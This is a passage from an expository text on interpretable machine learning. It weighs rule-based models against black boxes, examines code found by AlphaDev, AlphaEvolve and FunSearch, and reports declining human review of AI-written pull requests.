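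The larger tree could have predicted "yes" for every case, so its form did not rule out the better solution. The algorithm missed that solution because it fitted the tree to the training cases. With limited data, a restriction to small trees can make the rules more accurate as well as easier to read. C4 probably outperformed ID3 on credit card applications because it collapsed branches that ID3 would have kept. The argument from restricted classes doesn't show how much accuracy readable rules will lose, or whether they will lose any.

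### A price for each leaf

An algorithm can balance accuracy against size by minimizing a single score:

$$\text{score} = \text{error} + \lambda \times \text{number of leaves}$$

The error is the share of training cases the tree gets wrong, and λ is a number the user chooses. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, explains λ as the extra error a user would accept to have one fewer leaf. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a leaf only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point.

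Suppose one tree has 30 leaves and an error of 4 percent, and another has 6 leaves and an error of 5 percent. The tree with the lower score is chosen.

| λ | Score of the 30-leaf tree | Score of the 6-leaf tree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0430 | 0.0506 |
| 0.0004 | 0.0520 | 0.0524 |
| 0.001 | 0.0700 | 0.0560 |
| 0.01 | 0.3400 | 0.1100 |

The small tree has 24 fewer leaves and an error 0.01 higher, so it scores better once λ exceeds 0.01/24, or about 0.0004. At that value, the user accepts one extra mistake in every 2,400 cases for each leaf removed.

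The data can't determine λ, which depends on who needs to read the tree and how much harm a mistake does. In the pneumonia study, one percentage point of accuracy would be 142 of the 14,199 patients. A hospital might consider that far too many, unless a doctor who can read the smaller tree is likely to find a fault that affects more patients. The number of leaves is only a rough guide to readability.

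### Cutting rules down in AQ15

In *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15* (1986), Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues tested how removing most of a program's rules affected its accuracy. The program, AQ15, was a successor to the one that had learned the soybean rules. Its rule for each class was a list of alternative descriptions, which it ranked by how many training cases each covered. The researchers then removed the lowest-ranked descriptions.

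The researchers tested this on three sets of patient records from Ljubljana. For each set, AQ15 learned from 70 percent of the cases and classified the other 30 percent, and they averaged the results over four random splits.

| Task | All descriptions | Without those needed for only one training case | Best description for each class | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lymphography, 148 patients | 12 descriptions, 81% correct | 10, 80% | 4, 82% | 85% (estimate) |
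| Return of breast cancer, 286 patients | 41, 66% | 32, 66% | 2, 68% | 64% |
| Site of a primary tumour, 339 patients | 104, 39% | 42, 41% | 20, 29% | 42% |

In the first task, AQ15 dropped two thirds of its descriptions without losing accuracy. The apparent gain of one point is too small to matter, since it amounts to about two patients over all four tests. The breast cancer task, where the result looks more dramatic, is a poor test of how far a good set of rules can shrink, because neither set of rules did as well as a program that always predicted "no return". Such a program would have been right about 70 percent of the time, since the cancer did not return in 201 of the 286 patients in the public copy of the data.

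The tumour task is the most informative because accuracy first rose slightly and then fell sharply. Removing the 62 least useful descriptions did not reduce accuracy, probably because many of them fitted accidents of the training set. Removing another 22 lowered it by 12 points, or about half a point for each description. The task had 22 possible answers and few strong patterns, so a single description could not cover all the ways a tumour in one place might appear.

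The shorter rules also left out part of how AQ15 classified patients. If a patient matched no description exactly, AQ15 scored how closely the patient fitted each one and chose the class with the best score. Michalski and colleagues described this as dividing the meaning of a concept between the written rule and the method of interpreting it. A doctor could easily read the four descriptions for lymphography, but would have to calculate the scores to know how the program would classify some patients.

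Pruning decision trees gave a more consistent result. For the same three tasks, another program, ASSISTANT, removed some of the tests from its trees, and all three trees became smaller and more accurate.

### Rudin's case against a necessary trade-off

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls it a myth that more accurate models must be harder to interpret. Her claim is mainly about tables whose attributes are already meaningful, such as a person's age or number of missed payments. On such data, she argues, logistic regression and short rule lists often do about as well as neural networks or boosted trees (sums of many small decision trees). She accepts that deep neural networks have a large advantage on raw image and speech data.

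Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It draws on more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County in Florida, a list of three rules had similar error rates:

```
if the person is aged 18 to 20 and male then
    predict an arrest within two years
else if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has 2 or 3 prior offenses then
    predict an arrest within two years
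else if the person has more than 3 prior offenses then
    predict an arrest within two years
else
    predict no arrest
```

An induction program called CORELS produced this list. Its first rule treats young men differently from young women, and any reader can see this and argue about whether a court should do that. People outside the company that makes COMPAS cannot check it in this way.

However, COMPAS is weak evidence about learned models. According to Rudin, experts designed it by hand, and people could probably interpret it if the company published it. The comparison shows that a secret system was no more accurate than a public one. Rudin also cites studies of other algorithms, which are more relevant because they found that standard learning methods and readable ones predicted new offenses about equally well.

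Rudin gives a second example from credit scoring. In 2018 the company FICO ran a contest that asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. She reports that interpretable models did as well as black boxes on the contest's data, and her own team won a prize with one. She also helped develop CORELS, so she has an interest in the success of readable models.

Rudin also objects to comparing models on a fixed set of data, as most benchmarks do. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that included repair notes and accounts of cables going back to the 1890s. On any one version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent. The researchers gained much more by using the results to find and correct mistakes in the data. This process can find faults like the heart rates recorded as zero in the pneumonia data. A readable model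 that leads to better data may end up more accurate than a black box that started slightly ahead.

This argument supports using a readable model during development, but a company could use one to help correct its data and then train a black box on the corrected data. The black box would still have any accuracy advantage it had on clean data.

Rudin also points out that reviewers often reject papers that report little or no improvement, so researchers have a reason to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. This probably exaggerates the published gaps between algorithms. But people who invent readable methods have the same incentive, so it doesn't consistently favour either side.

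She proposes requiring organizations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are on the same task. This would at least make them try one, and a customer or regulator could then judge whether the difference in accuracy was worth the loss of readability.

### Rashomon sets

Rudin's explanation for why accurate readable models so often exist starts from the observation that many different models can be nearly as good as the best. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four people give different accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all models whose training error is within a margin θ of the lowest:

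$$\{\, f : \text{error}(f) \le \text{error}(\text{best}) + \theta \,\}$$

If the best tree has an error of 4 percent and the margin is one percentage point, the 6-leaf tree with 5 percent error is in the Rashomon set. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models under consideration that belong to this set. Rudin argues that a large set probably contains at least one simple model because it contains so many models.

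Semenova and colleagues first work this out for an artificial case in which the simple models are a random sample of all models. If 1 percent of all models are accurate and 459 models are simple, the chance that at least one simple model is accurate is about 99 percent. In practice, simple models are not a random sample. The accurate models could be billions of large networks that differ only in small details, with no readable model among them.

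Their second argument, which does not rely on a random sample, assumes that for every accurate complicated model there is a simple one that makes nearly the same predictions, and that models with similar predictions have similar errors. A large and varied Rashomon set must then contain several simple models. The argument is valid, but people who believe in the trade-off would reject the first assumption, because they dispute whether a small tree can imitate an accurate complicated model.

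Semenova and colleagues ran experiments on 38 public datasets. They estimated the Rashomon ratio by sampling decision trees seven tests deep, with a margin of five percentage points, and compared five standard algorithms, two of which they counted as simple. On the datasets with the largest ratios, all five algorithms had training errors within about five points of each other and did almost as well on new cases.

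Even the "large" ratios were only about 10⁻³⁷ percent, probably mainly because the calculation counts every way of labeling the leaves. A full tree seven tests deep has 128 leaves, and only one of the 2¹²⁸ ways to label them gives every leaf its best class. One in 2¹²⁸ is about 3 × 10⁻³⁷ percent. By this rough estimate, a ratio of 10⁻³⁷ percent means that about a third of the possible arrangements of tests were accurate once each leaf had its best class. A ratio of 10⁻⁴⁰ percent, which the study counted as small, would mean about one in 3,000.

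The five-point margin is a more serious weakness. When the best model is wrong only 4 percent of the time, a model that makes more than twice as many mistakes would still count as about equally good. The results therefore support the claim that simple models are often roughly as accurate as complicated ones, but not the claim that their accuracy is usually within one point.

Measuring the Rashomon ratio directly takes a lot of computing. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends running several different kinds of algorithm on the data instead. If they perform about equally, a simple model may well match them. The 1997 pneumonia data fit this pattern, since eight methods had very similar results and one of the resulting models needed only nine attributes.

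Noise in the data helps explain when this happens. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) show that noisier datasets lead to larger Rashomon ratios under the usual ways of training models. In the example with 60 percent "yes" cases, a complicated model could learn nothing about the group that would help with new cases, so a simple model lost no accuracy. Crime, health and lending outcomes often depend a good deal on this kind of chance. A chess ending involves no chance, so every extra test that handles a rare position correctly makes the program more accurate.

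A large Rashomon set also has a drawback for the people a model classifies. Two models with error rates of 5 percent may disagree on up to 10 percent of cases, so a lender's choice between them could decide whether someone gets a loan. Rudin thinks the variety is an advantage, since an expert can choose the model that is easiest to interpret. A rejected applicant may still reasonably ask why the lender chose that model.

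### Finding the best small tree or list

Algorithms may fail to find a simple and accurate model even when one exists. Rudin complains that methods like ID3, which choose one test at a time, can use 200 conditions when five would be just as accurate. The alternative is to search for the tree or list with the lowest possible score. This problem is NP-complete for decision trees, so no known method is fast in every case.

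CORELS finds the best rule list without trying every possible list. It builds lists one rule at a time, starting from the top, and keeps the best complete list found so far. Suppose that list scores 0.10 and λ is 0.01. The program then reaches a partial list of two rules that already gets 8.5 percent of the training cases wrong. Adding rules further down can't correct those mistakes, because the first rule that matches a case determines its prediction. Any list that starts with these two rules will therefore score at least 0.085 + 0.02 = 0.105, so the program can discard them all. With 100 candidate rules, this one step eliminates about eight billion lists of seven rules.

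The program saves more time by detecting when two partial lists contain the same rules in a different order. Both cover the same cases, so it needs to continue only with the one that makes fewer mistakes. It also stores the training cases that match each rule as a string of ones and zeros, which a computer can compare quickly. With these shortcuts, CORELS found the best list for the Broward County data in less than a minute, according to Rudin.

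Once a test has split the cases into two groups, the best subtree for one group doesn't depend on the other. Exact search for decision trees can therefore solve each group separately and reuse the answer if another sequence of tests produces the same group.

These methods guarantee the lowest score only for the training cases, attributes and value of λ that the user supplies. Some programs accept only yes-or-no attributes. Schwartz and colleagues therefore split each numerical attribute at its median, so their exact search could not use a more informative threshold. The search ran out of memory on two of their 20 datasets.

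The improvement over older methods is not always large. Rudin herself notes that one company's optimized trees were often no more accurate than those from CART, a step-by-step algorithm published in 1984.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 public datasets. It tested the seven classification methods on 79 two-class datasets. Ordinary decision trees could be at most six tests deep. The scores of most methods overlapped heavily, and no stable ranking emerged. The explainable boosting machine had a slight lead. It adds up a separate curve for each attribute, much like the 2015 pneumonia model. Methods that search for especially small models took much longer to train.

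On the 137 datasets where the task was to predict a number, the choice of readable method mattered much more. Explainable boosting machines and a method that searches for short mathematical formulas did best, while linear models were near the bottom. A different readable model would have recovered much of the accuracy lost with a linear model, so someone who tried only a linear model might have overestimated how much accuracy they had to give up for readability.

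Comparing interpretable methods only with each other can't show how much less accurate they are than the best black box. Billa and colleagues cite an earlier study by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but that study concentrated on additive models, which sum a separate effect for each attribute. Each effect can be drawn as a curve, which is easier to inspect than a neural network, but a person can't apply 30 curves to a new case mentally.

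Black-box models have also improved since Rudin made her case. Tabular foundation models are neural networks pretrained to make predictions from tables. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares one of them, TabPFN, with XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees. Across 49 classification datasets, TabPFN averaged 0.854 and XGBoost 0.828, a difference of 0.026 (95 percent confidence interval 0.010 to 0.047). A small tree that matched XGBoost on those datasets would still score lower than TabPFN on average.

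Tests of pretrained models such as TabPFN need care because the training data may include the test cases. *RO-FIGS* (2025), a comparison of tree-based methods, moved its TabPFN results to an appendix because TabPFN had already been trained on some of the datasets. Such overlap can inflate a black-box model's measured accuracy and make its advantage over readable rules look larger than it is.

#### Letting a tree pass on the hard cases

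Schwartz and colleagues measured more directly how much accuracy is lost by keeping rules readable, using a decision tree that can pass some cases to a black box. Suppose a leaf contains 100 training cases, 80 of them in the same class, and the black box classifies 95 correctly. The tree would make 20 mistakes on these cases and the black box only five, but the program adds a penalty for each case that loses its readable explanation. It passes the cases on if the penalty is less than 0.15 mistakes per case. A higher penalty produces a tree that classifies more cases itself.

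They averaged the accuracy of the combined system over 15 datasets:

| Minimum share of cases the tree decides itself | Exact search | CART |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 86.08% | 85.46% |
| 50% | 85.36% | 85.25% |
| 75% | 84.13% | 83.93% |

With exact search, raising the minimum from 25 to 75 percent lowered accuracy by about two points. Accuracy fell by 0.72 points in the first half of that increase and 1.23 in the second, which makes sense because the tree doesn't have to decide the cases it handles worst. A tree that had to decide every case would probably lose more accuracy. These averages leave out the two largest datasets and three logical puzzles that CART can't solve.

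On these datasets, exact search was only slightly more accurate than CART. This is some evidence against Rudin's view that step-by-step methods lose a lot of accuracy, although the black box may have hidden some of CART's mistakes by making the predictions for its weakest leaves.

For many purposes, a mixed system may be a good compromise. A bank could give most applicants the exact rule that decided their case and send the rest to a person or a more complicated model. But the applicants who didn't get a rule would be those with difficult cases, and they may have the most reason to ask for one.

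A black box can also help to produce readable rules. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) describes a method that trains boosted trees and then selects 5 to 30 rules from them. In tests by the method's developers, these rules were consistently more accurate than those from programs that built an equally small model directly. Part of the apparent loss of accuracy in readable models may therefore come from poor search, and a better way to choose the same number of rules can reduce it.

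### What the rules can mention

The accuracy a small tree loses also depends on the attributes. Suppose each case is a row of ten bits, each 0 or 1, and belongs to the class "odd" if the number of ones is odd and "even" otherwise. Changing any bit changes the class, so if a path through the tree leaves one bit untested, its leaf will contain equal numbers of odd and even cases. A correct tree therefore has to test all ten bits on every path, which takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, leaves.

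Now add one attribute, "the number of ones is odd". A tree with two leaves is enough.

Penalizing size makes the difference even greater. With λ at 0.001, the correct tree over single bits scores 1.024, while a one-leaf tree that always predicts "odd" scores 0.501, so exact search would select the one-leaf tree. With the new attribute, the correct tree scores 0.002. Someone who saw only the first two scores might think the task was too complicated for readable rules, even though it only requires counting to ten.

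The three puzzles that Schwartz and colleagues left out of their averages are similar, and exact search did better on them than CART. But exact search can't make the correct tree smaller than the attributes allow.

Rudin's claim assumes that the data already have meaningful attributes, and people usually have to supply them. Quinlan's second set of chess attributes produced a tree a quarter the size of the tree from his first set, with the same answers. If experts have chosen the attributes well, the best small tree may be as accurate as any black box. Otherwise, a neural network has an advantage because it can combine raw measurements in ways that nobody has named.

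The form of the rules also affects how readable they are. Gaines gave his program Induct the 3,196 descriptions from Shapiro's chess ending with king and pawn against king and rook, without the experts' division into subproblems. It produced a correct set of defaults and exceptions that he judged about as simple as the version based on the experts' subproblems. He didn't test the set on readers, and it used attributes that the experts had helped to develop, but the result suggests that the unstructured tree was hard to read partly because the solution was written as a tree.

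A new attribute keeps the rules readable only if people can understand the attribute. An attribute such as "the network predicts a default" would reduce a complicated lending decision to a tree with two leaves, but people would learn nothing about the decision from reading it.

Schwartz and colleagues combined neural networks with a decision tree to identify 200 species of birds in photographs. One network predicted from the pixels which of 112 recognizable features were present. A decision tree up to eight tests deep then identified the species or passed the photograph to another network. The system was as accurate as a standard model that used a network with about 60,000 parameters instead of the tree, and the tree classified 57 percent of the photographs itself. The tree's rules don't explain how the first network recognized a feature, but a birdwatcher can check whether the feature is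 in the photograph.

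## Programs found by automated search and language models

ID3 and CORELS can only arrange human-supplied attributes into a tree or a list of rules. Other systems search for complete programs, which can include arithmetic, loops and stored data. The user supplies a way to score programs. The system generates candidates, runs them on tests, keeps the best, varies those and tests again.

Some of these systems build programs from machine instructions, each of which performs one small step, such as copying a number. These systems have few kinds of instruction to choose from, but the programs they produce are hard to read. In other systems, a language model writes source code in a language such as Python, usually with variable names and comments, and can change many lines at once.

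### AlphaDev's sorting routines

Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, treated writing a sorting routine as a single-player game played by a program called AlphaDev. Each move adds one machine instruction. AlphaDev earns a reward for sorting test sequences correctly and for keeping the routine short or fast. It uses a neural network to identify promising instructions and looks several moves ahead before choosing one.

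The researchers compared its routines with the best human ones they knew of.

| Numbers to sort | Instructions, human | Instructions, AlphaDev | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 3 | 18 | 17 | – |
| Exactly 4 | 28 | 28 | – |
| Exactly 5 | 46 | 42 | – |
| Up to 3 | 33 | 21 | 3.9% |
| Up to 4 | 66 | 37 | 5.3% |
| Up to 5 | 115 | 63 | 5.8% |

The time savings come from separate runs in which AlphaDev searched for faster programs instead of shorter ones. The savings are small, but LLVM added the routines for sorting exactly three, four and five numbers to its standard C++ library, which several million people use.

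People could later explain part of AlphaDev's improvement. One step in the usual routine for sorting three numbers takes *A*, *B* and *C* and puts the smallest first. An earlier step already ensures that *B* is no larger than *C*, so the smallest of the three must be the smaller of *A* and *B*. AlphaDev's routine leaves out the comparison with *C* and saves an instruction. Programmers who understand this shortcut can also use it in larger sorting routines.

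The shortcut depends on the earlier step. In full, AlphaDev's version of this step outputs

$$\min(A,B), \quad \max(\min(A,C),B), \quad \max(A,C)$$

With 5, 2 and 7, the instructions produce 2, 5, 7, which is correct. With 5, 7 and 2, where *B* is larger than *C*, they produce 5, 7, 5 and lose the 2. The requirement that *B* be no larger than *C* doesn't appear in the instructions, so a programmer who copied them into another program without knowing why they work could easily introduce a bug.

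#### An independent test

Google DeepMind (2023) announced that AlphaDev had surpassed algorithms that scientists and engineers had refined over decades. Mankowitz and colleagues also reported a brute-force search of roughly 10³² programs, which they said proved that sorting three numbers requires a program of at least 17 instructions.

*Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) presents two programs shorter than AlphaDev's, one with 14 instructions and a loop, and the other with 15 instructions and no branches. The brute-force search by AlphaDev's developers may have been correct for a narrower set of programs than the claim implied, since they used only some of the processor's instructions. Neri's 15-instruction program uses a small table of stored positions, which their search may not have allowed.

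Neri also wrote a plain C++ routine to sort three numbers and timed it against AlphaDev's. AlphaDev's took 6 to 29 percent longer, depending on the compiler and processor, even though it is one instruction shorter than the 18 that recent compilers produce from the C++ routine. Neri thought somebody had very likely written his routine before. He tested only the routine for three numbers, so AlphaDev's longer routines may still be improvements, but his result shows how much a claim to beat human programmers depends on which human program is used for comparison.

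### AlphaEvolve

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, described a Google DeepMind system in which language models write the candidates:

1. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which runs a candidate and returns one or more scores.
2. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier program from its database and puts it in a prompt with its scores and some other good programs.
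3. A language model proposes changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the new program, often starting with easy tests so that bad candidates fail quickly.
5. AlphaEvolve stores promising programs, including some unusual ones, so that the search doesn't settle on one idea too early.

AlphaEvolve can change files of several hundred lines and needs thousands of proposals, whereas FunSearch, an earlier system, could change only one function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions.

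| Task | Baseline | Reported result | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines in data centres | Rule already in use | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity | Simulation on new workloads, then measurement in use |
| Dividing large matrix multiplications into blocks | Rule designed by experts | 23% faster on average | Half the problem sizes held back for testing |
| Attention, a core calculation in language models | Code already optimized by a compiler | 32% faster | Random inputs, then a review by experts |
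| Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers | 49 multiplications | 48 multiplications | Exact algebra |
| Spheres that can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 | Exact geometry |

Google measured the first three results itself, and outsiders would need its workloads and programs to repeat the measurements. Outsiders can check the two mathematical results because the researchers published the solutions. For the spheres, a computer only has to confirm that each touches the central one and that none of the 175,528 pairs overlap. Nobody has to read the program that found the arrangement, because it is no longer needed once the arrangement is known. A rule for assigning jobs has to handle new jobs for as long as Google uses it, so people may still need to read it.

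AlphaEvolve also simplified part of a computer chip by removing unnecessary bits. The chip's designers confirmed that the change was correct, but other design tools had independently found the same saving.

### How much the search adds

Other groups soon built similar systems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a follow-up on AlphaEvolve's mathematical work, lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents another. In its developers' own comparisons, it matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks and, with equal budgets, beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems. By 2026 engineers were applying AlphaEvolve to more specialized code. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes its use on programs that calculate with encrypted data.

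Much simpler methods may work as well as code evolution. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared two simple methods with popular code-evolution systems on mathematical problems, packing and routing rules of the kind FunSearch produces, machine-learning contests, and the design of scaffolds (code that guides a language model through a task). The simple methods matched or beat the popular systems in every area. On the mathematical problems, how people had defined the space of possible programs mattered far more than the search method, much as Quinlan's choice of attributes mattered more than ID3 did in his two-ply chess trees.

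In the scaffold experiments, noisy scores also led every automated search to choose a scaffold worse than a simple majority vote. Suppose 100 candidate programs each answer 70 percent of questions correctly in the long run, and the evaluator gives each one 100 questions. By luck, the best will probably score a little over 80 percent. A system that keeps the top scorer will report a gain of ten points when there has been none.

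Novikov and colleagues, however, found that AlphaEvolve's results on two mathematical tasks got worse when it could not build on its earlier programs. Both findings could be true, since the tasks and baselines differed, but researchers should try a simpler method before crediting a result to evolutionary search.

### Reading a rule found by AlphaEvolve

Google chose AlphaEvolve over a neural network for assigning jobs partly because people can read the result. Google DeepMind (2025) lists interpretability, easier debugging and predictability among the advantages. The rule is short enough for a reader to judge. For each machine, let *c* be the share of its free processor capacity that the job would use, and *m* the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

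$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

Borg, the program that manages the data centres, prefers machines with higher scores, though it also considers other objectives. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory:

| Machine | Free processors | Free memory | *c* | *m* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| B | 20 | 16 GB | 0.1 | 0.5 | −5.8 |
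| C | 20 | 80 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |

Machine B scores worst because the job would use half its memory but only a tenth of its processors. Later jobs might then use up the rest of the memory and leave processors idle. The two fractions in the formula penalize this imbalance, and an engineer can easily see why.

The preference for C over A is harder to explain. The first two terms favour the machine with the most room, whereas a common packing method fills the fullest container that still has space. The formula doesn't show why the opposite works at Google, and the main evidence that it works is the measured 0.7 percent.

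The variable names are also misleading. The published code calls *c* and *m* "cpu_residual" and "mem_residual", but a residual is what is left over, and these variables are the shares the job uses up. A reader who trusted the names would think the rule prefers machines with little left over, and so expect A to beat C. The names may have come from the older rule, which AlphaEvolve used as its starting point. Readers can catch the mistake by working through an example, but they will probably miss it if they read quickly.

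A person can therefore read the rule and apply it with a calculator, but the code justifies only part of it. AlphaEvolve can also use a language model to grade candidates for simplicity and add the grade to their scores. This resembles penalizing a decision tree for each leaf, and neither method tests whether people understand the result.

### Language models' rules for packing bins

Independent researchers have done more work on FunSearch's bin-packing rules. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and the program must put each into a bin without knowing what comes next, using as few bins as possible. Best Fit, a standard hand-written rule, puts each item in the fullest bin that has room. *Data-Driven Discovery of Interpretable Kalman Filter Variants through Large Language Models* (2025) repeated the experiment with a different system. That system's rule and FunSearch's both beat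 Best Fit on the standard test sets.

FunSearch's developers said its programs tend to be interpretable. Herrmann and Pallez (2025) examined that claim in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*. The easiest rule to interpret, for bins that hold 150 units and items of 20 to 100 units, has 11 if-then statements, about half of which never affect a decision. In effect, the rule uses a bin if the item would leave at most 7 units free, and otherwise uses the first bin with more than 21 units left over.

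Suppose an item of size 40 arrives and the only bin in use has 55 units free. Best Fit puts the item there and leaves 15 units, which no later item can use because the smallest item is 20 units. FunSearch's rule opens a new bin and saves the 55 units for an item that fits better. The rule used about 2 percent fewer bins than Best Fit with 500 items, but it did worse on average with fewer than 90, probably because too few items arrived later to fill the spaces it had saved.

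A second rule, for a different mix of item sizes, is only a few lines long but much harder to understand. It calculates a score for each bin and then subtracts the score of the previous bin in the list, although the order of the list has no obvious connection with good packing. Herrmann and Pallez could not explain the rule's behaviour from the code, so they ran it alongside a simpler rule, recorded where the two disagreed, and found a rough description. If an item exactly fills a bin, the rule uses that bin. Otherwise it uses the emptiest bin that would have more than about 20 units left, or opens a new one. The number 20 does not appear in the code. Being able to read the source code helped them very little, since they would have needed the same experiments to study a neural network.

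They then wrote a rule of their own with two thresholds, *a* and *b*:

```
if the item would leave at most a units in some bin then
    use the fullest such bin
else if it would leave at least b units in some bin then
    use one of those bins
else
    open a new bin
```

With the best thresholds, the hand-written rule used 0.71 percent fewer bins than FunSearch's first rule and 0.12 percent fewer than its second. Herrmann and Pallez found the thresholds in a few minutes on a laptop. They may have chosen them on the same cases they used for scoring, so the margin of 0.12 percent is too small to mean much. The hand-written rule has a clearer advantage when the item sizes change, because a person can adjust its two thresholds. FunSearch's rules do badly on other mixes of items, as *Beyond the Hype* (2025), a benchmark of evolved and hand-designed rules, had already found.

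People learned something from FunSearch here, although how much is open to dispute. Herrmann and Pallez argue that language models contributed optimization but no real insight, since people had to work out the principle by experiment. But their own rule generalizes FunSearch's first one, and they admit that knowing something better than Best Fit existed may have helped.

### More code than people can review

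Herrmann and Pallez needed several rounds of experiments to understand a few lines of code. A company whose programmers use language models every day has far more code to check.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests its engineers merged. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before merging it into the main code. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025, and the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-authored. AI's exact contribution is uncertain because developers chose when to start using it, but the study's main estimate is that AI use raised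 a developer's output to about 1.46 times its earlier level.

The number of pull requests across the company grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

If these percentages have the same starting point as the growth figures, 11 of every 100 pull requests originally had no human review. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were later 310, about 99 of them without human review. The number without human review therefore grew about ninefold, much faster than the total.

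He and colleagues describe the rate at which developers merged pull requests as essentially flat, although it fell from 91 to 85 percent. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes declined slightly. These figures are reasonable evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse. But a merge rate can easily be high when reviewers approve changes without comment, and people undo a change only if they notice a fault and trace it to that change.

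Neither measure shows whether anybody understands the code. A reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without comment, or may comment only on a spelling mistake. To measure understanding, the company could pick some merged changes at random and ask their authors and reviewers to predict what the code would do in new cases, as Muggleton and colleagues did with learned rules.

The company was unusually keen on AI, but similar signs appear elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed public code from 224 organizations. When a pull request showed no sign of AI use, someone other than its author reviewed it about 80 percent of the time. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traceable AI use. This gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, so a few very active accounts may explain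 most of it. For accounts that ran many AI agents, the review rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent, or to 40 percent among projects that were active throughout.

In the open-source projects studied in *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people made with AI were closed without explicit review. Contributors who owned little of a project's code got these requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

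### Tests and proofs without a reader

For a few programs, tests can entirely replace reading the code. Three numbers can be in only 13 orders, counting ties. A routine that only compares numbers and moves them treats 1, 2, 3 the same as 10, 20, 30, so 13 tests are enough to show that it sorts any three numbers correctly. These tests cover every case, as a complete table does for a chess ending. Five numbers need 541 tests, which a computer can still run almost instantly.

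Most programs have too many possible inputs to test them all, and random tests can easily miss a rare fault. Google used random inputs to check the attention code during the search, so it also had experts confirm that the final version was correct for every input.

A formal proof can establish that a program meets a written specification for every input, and a computer can check each step of the proof. People can then know that the program meets the specification without understanding how the program works. They still have to decide whether the specification is right, and the proof does not cover requirements missing from the specification.

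A specification for a sorting program might require only that each number in the output be at least as large as the one before. A program that ignores its input and always writes 0, 0, 0 provably meets this specification, and a search for short, fast programs would probably find it because it does almost no computation. To exclude it, the specification must also require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. AlphaDev's tests compared each output with the correct one, so they would have rejected this program.

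Engineers can also limit the harm done by a rule that nobody has read. Borg first finds the machines that can run a job, and uses AlphaEvolve's formula only to rank them. Even a bad formula could not put a job on a machine without enough memory, though it could waste a lot of capacity.

Writing a good specification can take as long as writing rules by hand. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months finding the hidden constraints that would lead it to valid solutions. Like the pathologists who used ripple-down rules, they often recognized what was missing only after seeing results.

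This works only if the mistake is visible in the results. Proving that a program correctly predicts deaths in hospital records would not have exposed the danger of the pneumonia project's asthma rule, because the specification would have left out the effect of intensive care.
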